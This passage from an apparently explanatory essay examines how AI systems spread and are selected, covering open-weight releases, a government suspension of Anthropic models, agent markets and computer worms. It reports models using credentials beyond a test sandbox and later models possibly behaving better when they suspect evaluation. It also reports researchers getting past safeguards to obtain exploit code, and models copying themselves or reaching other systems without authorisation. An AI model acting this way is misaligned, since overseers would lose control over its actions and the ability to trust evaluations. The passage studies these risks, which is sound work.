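Moonshot's restraint reduced the model's successes on this test by about a tenth. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone who wanted a more capable open model for hacking could download DeepSeek's. One developer's restraint therefore did little to limit what was available. It doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much either. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and in early December it led open-weight models on an index of general ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

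Moonshot's best opportunity to remove the material was before release, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering update, people could have kept running it for as long as they liked. People can also train published weights further, so anyone with the skill and computing power can try to restore abilities that a developer has removed.

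Open models can all be copied freely, but they don't spread equally. The US standards agency NIST found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in the month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. But they suggest that users select strongly among open models, even though no developer can withdraw one.

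### A government withdraws a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially halt new releases.

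The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

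The last of the five conditions for selecting expansion is that nobody reliably punishes taking. This case shows that a government can punish the developer of a closed model worldwide within hours, but not that it can do so reliably. The order hit one company's models while others that could do much the same stayed on sale. A penalty that misses most of the systems with a trait does little to select against that trait. The government was also worried about what people might do with the model, and had not accused the model of seeking anything for itself.

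The order had more effect on how Anthropic behaves. The company promised to give the government early access to future models for testing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Five months of redesign

Anthropic has measured how often its models overstep limits on their access. It placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). An agent that ignores such limits can acquire resources more easily, though using someone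 else's credentials to finish a task is not the same as wanting more resources.

Redesign on this scale can easily outweigh selection. Suppose Mythos 5 and a rival model with a rate of 3.3% each handle half of all work. If Mythos 5's share then grows to 60% because customers prefer it, the average rate rises from about 21% to 25%. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 cuts the average to about 3%. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers can retrain systems faster than selection can make them worse, at least when developers know what to look for and run all the copies themselves.

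However, the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses separate tests in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

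Suppose that Mythos 5.2 always behaves well when it suspects a test and is otherwise no better than Mythos 5. To bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios. If it did so in only 43%, the rate would still be about 22%, so most of the improvement would have to be real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That is often enough to explain the whole fall, if merely considering the possibility changes what the model does. Nobody has published how often suspicion changed the model's behaviour in the sandbox itself, which would settle the matter.

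### Growth that no system seeks

AI agents can use more and more computing power without seeking it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI services to grow as agents become better and more efficient. For example, if a new design halves the computing power needed to plan a delivery route, and shipping firms respond by ordering three times as many plans, total use rises by 50%, entirely because of customer demand.

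The launch of GPT-5 produced a similar rise in the use of reasoning models, which need much more computing power per question because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the share of ChatGPT Plus subscribers who used them each day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%. Few people had selected a reasoning model by hand, but GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. Within days, OpenAI's choice of a default setting changed what millions of people used.

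Those figures are from August 2025, and use has grown a lot since then. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" three days after releasing it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have also multiplied. None of this growth required an agent that sought it, because people kept paying for work they wanted done.

To find out whether agents were also becoming acquisitive, an auditor would have to compare the computing power they use on jobs of the same difficulty. If total use rises while use per job stays flat, growing demand is the likely cause. If use per job rises too, the agents may be taking more than they need, or they may be producing better answers, as reasoning models do, so the auditor would also have to check the quality of the work.

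Hendrycks argued that people hesitate to switch off agents they depend on. Growth can therefore make selection harder to control, even if no agent seeks that growth.

### When agents hire agents

So far, people have made most of the choices that determine which AI systems spread. Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind describe how that could change if agents start to trade with one another on a large scale. In one example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One accepts a payment from the other to give way, and can spend it on a later request. In another example, a robot pays an online agent to tell it whether the price it has been offered for a job is fair.

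In such a market, a person may choose only the first agent in a long chain. That agent hires others based on their price and record, and they hire others in turn. Agents that do useful work build a reputation and can charge more. If their operators then run more copies of whichever agents earn the most, purchases by other agents will largely decide which agents multiply, even if nobody deliberately gives up control.

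People could not review these purchases one by one. Someone who spent a minute on each would review 480 in an eight-hour day, while an agent making ten deals a second would complete 288,000 in the same time. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to high-speed share trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour, before most people could react.

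A firm that wants to keep people in charge also faces a collective problem. Tomašev and colleagues call a market "permeable" if what happens among AI agents easily affects the human economy, and vice versa. A market's permeability depends on everyone who connects to it, so no single firm can seal it off. A shipping company that required human approval for every deal would be safer from its own agents' mistakes, but it might lose business to faster competitors, and a crash among their agents could still hurt it.

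Early studies suggest that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so people who can afford the best agents could get richer and buy still better ones. This would favour agents with rich owners, whatever the agents' dispositions. An acquisitive agent would benefit from this only if acquiring things made its owner richer or if it could keep some of the gains.

The team's proposed remedies include digital credentials for agents that a regulator can revoke, and a legal ban on trade with unregistered agents. Automated overseers would watch the market and freeze suspicious accounts. A second automated layer would review these cases and pass the hardest to human experts. Everyone's agent could also start with the same budget, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, although cleverer agents might still bid better.

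These measures could restore reliable punishment, but AI systems would do most of the punishing, and people might never notice an agent that had learned to get past the automated overseers. Much would depend on which behaviour was rewarded in the market. Tomašev and colleagues think a good reputation system could make honest dealing more profitable than selfishness, in which case selection among agents would favour honesty with hardly any human involvement. But their proposal is a design, and they have no data from a working market of this kind, so which traits would win is still a guess.

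### What computer worms suggest

Software has been spreading without permission for decades. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it stayed anyway. Copies piled up until the machines slowed so much that the people who ran them noticed. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes, but it soon clogged the networks it needed to spread. Both worms would have been harder to notice if they had multiplied less.

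Boudry regards worms and viruses as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to attack, and some disguise their code each time they copy themselves, yet they have never come close to taking over the internet. He expects that AI systems that escape won't either. One of his readers adds that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else, and that a system trying to improve itself would have to steal so much computing power that it couldn't stay hidden.

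The history of computer worms is good evidence that people can contain self-spreading software when they have a reason to. It is weaker evidence about selection, because worms hardly evolve. The changes they make to disguise their code don't affect its behaviour, and human programmers have added nearly all of worms' new abilities.

Size would limit the spread of an AI system more than it limits a worm. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, whereas Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. But a worm can use only the security flaws its author knew about, so a software update can stop it. An AI agent might find new flaws as it spread, and the hacking scores of open models suggest that many people can now run a system with some of that skill. By 2026 some AI systems had copied themselves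 without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Neither the copying nor the unauthorised access amounts to a population that spreads on its own.

Worms have also always run on stolen computing time, which gives the owners of infected machines a reason to remove them. An agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would not give a cloud company that reason.
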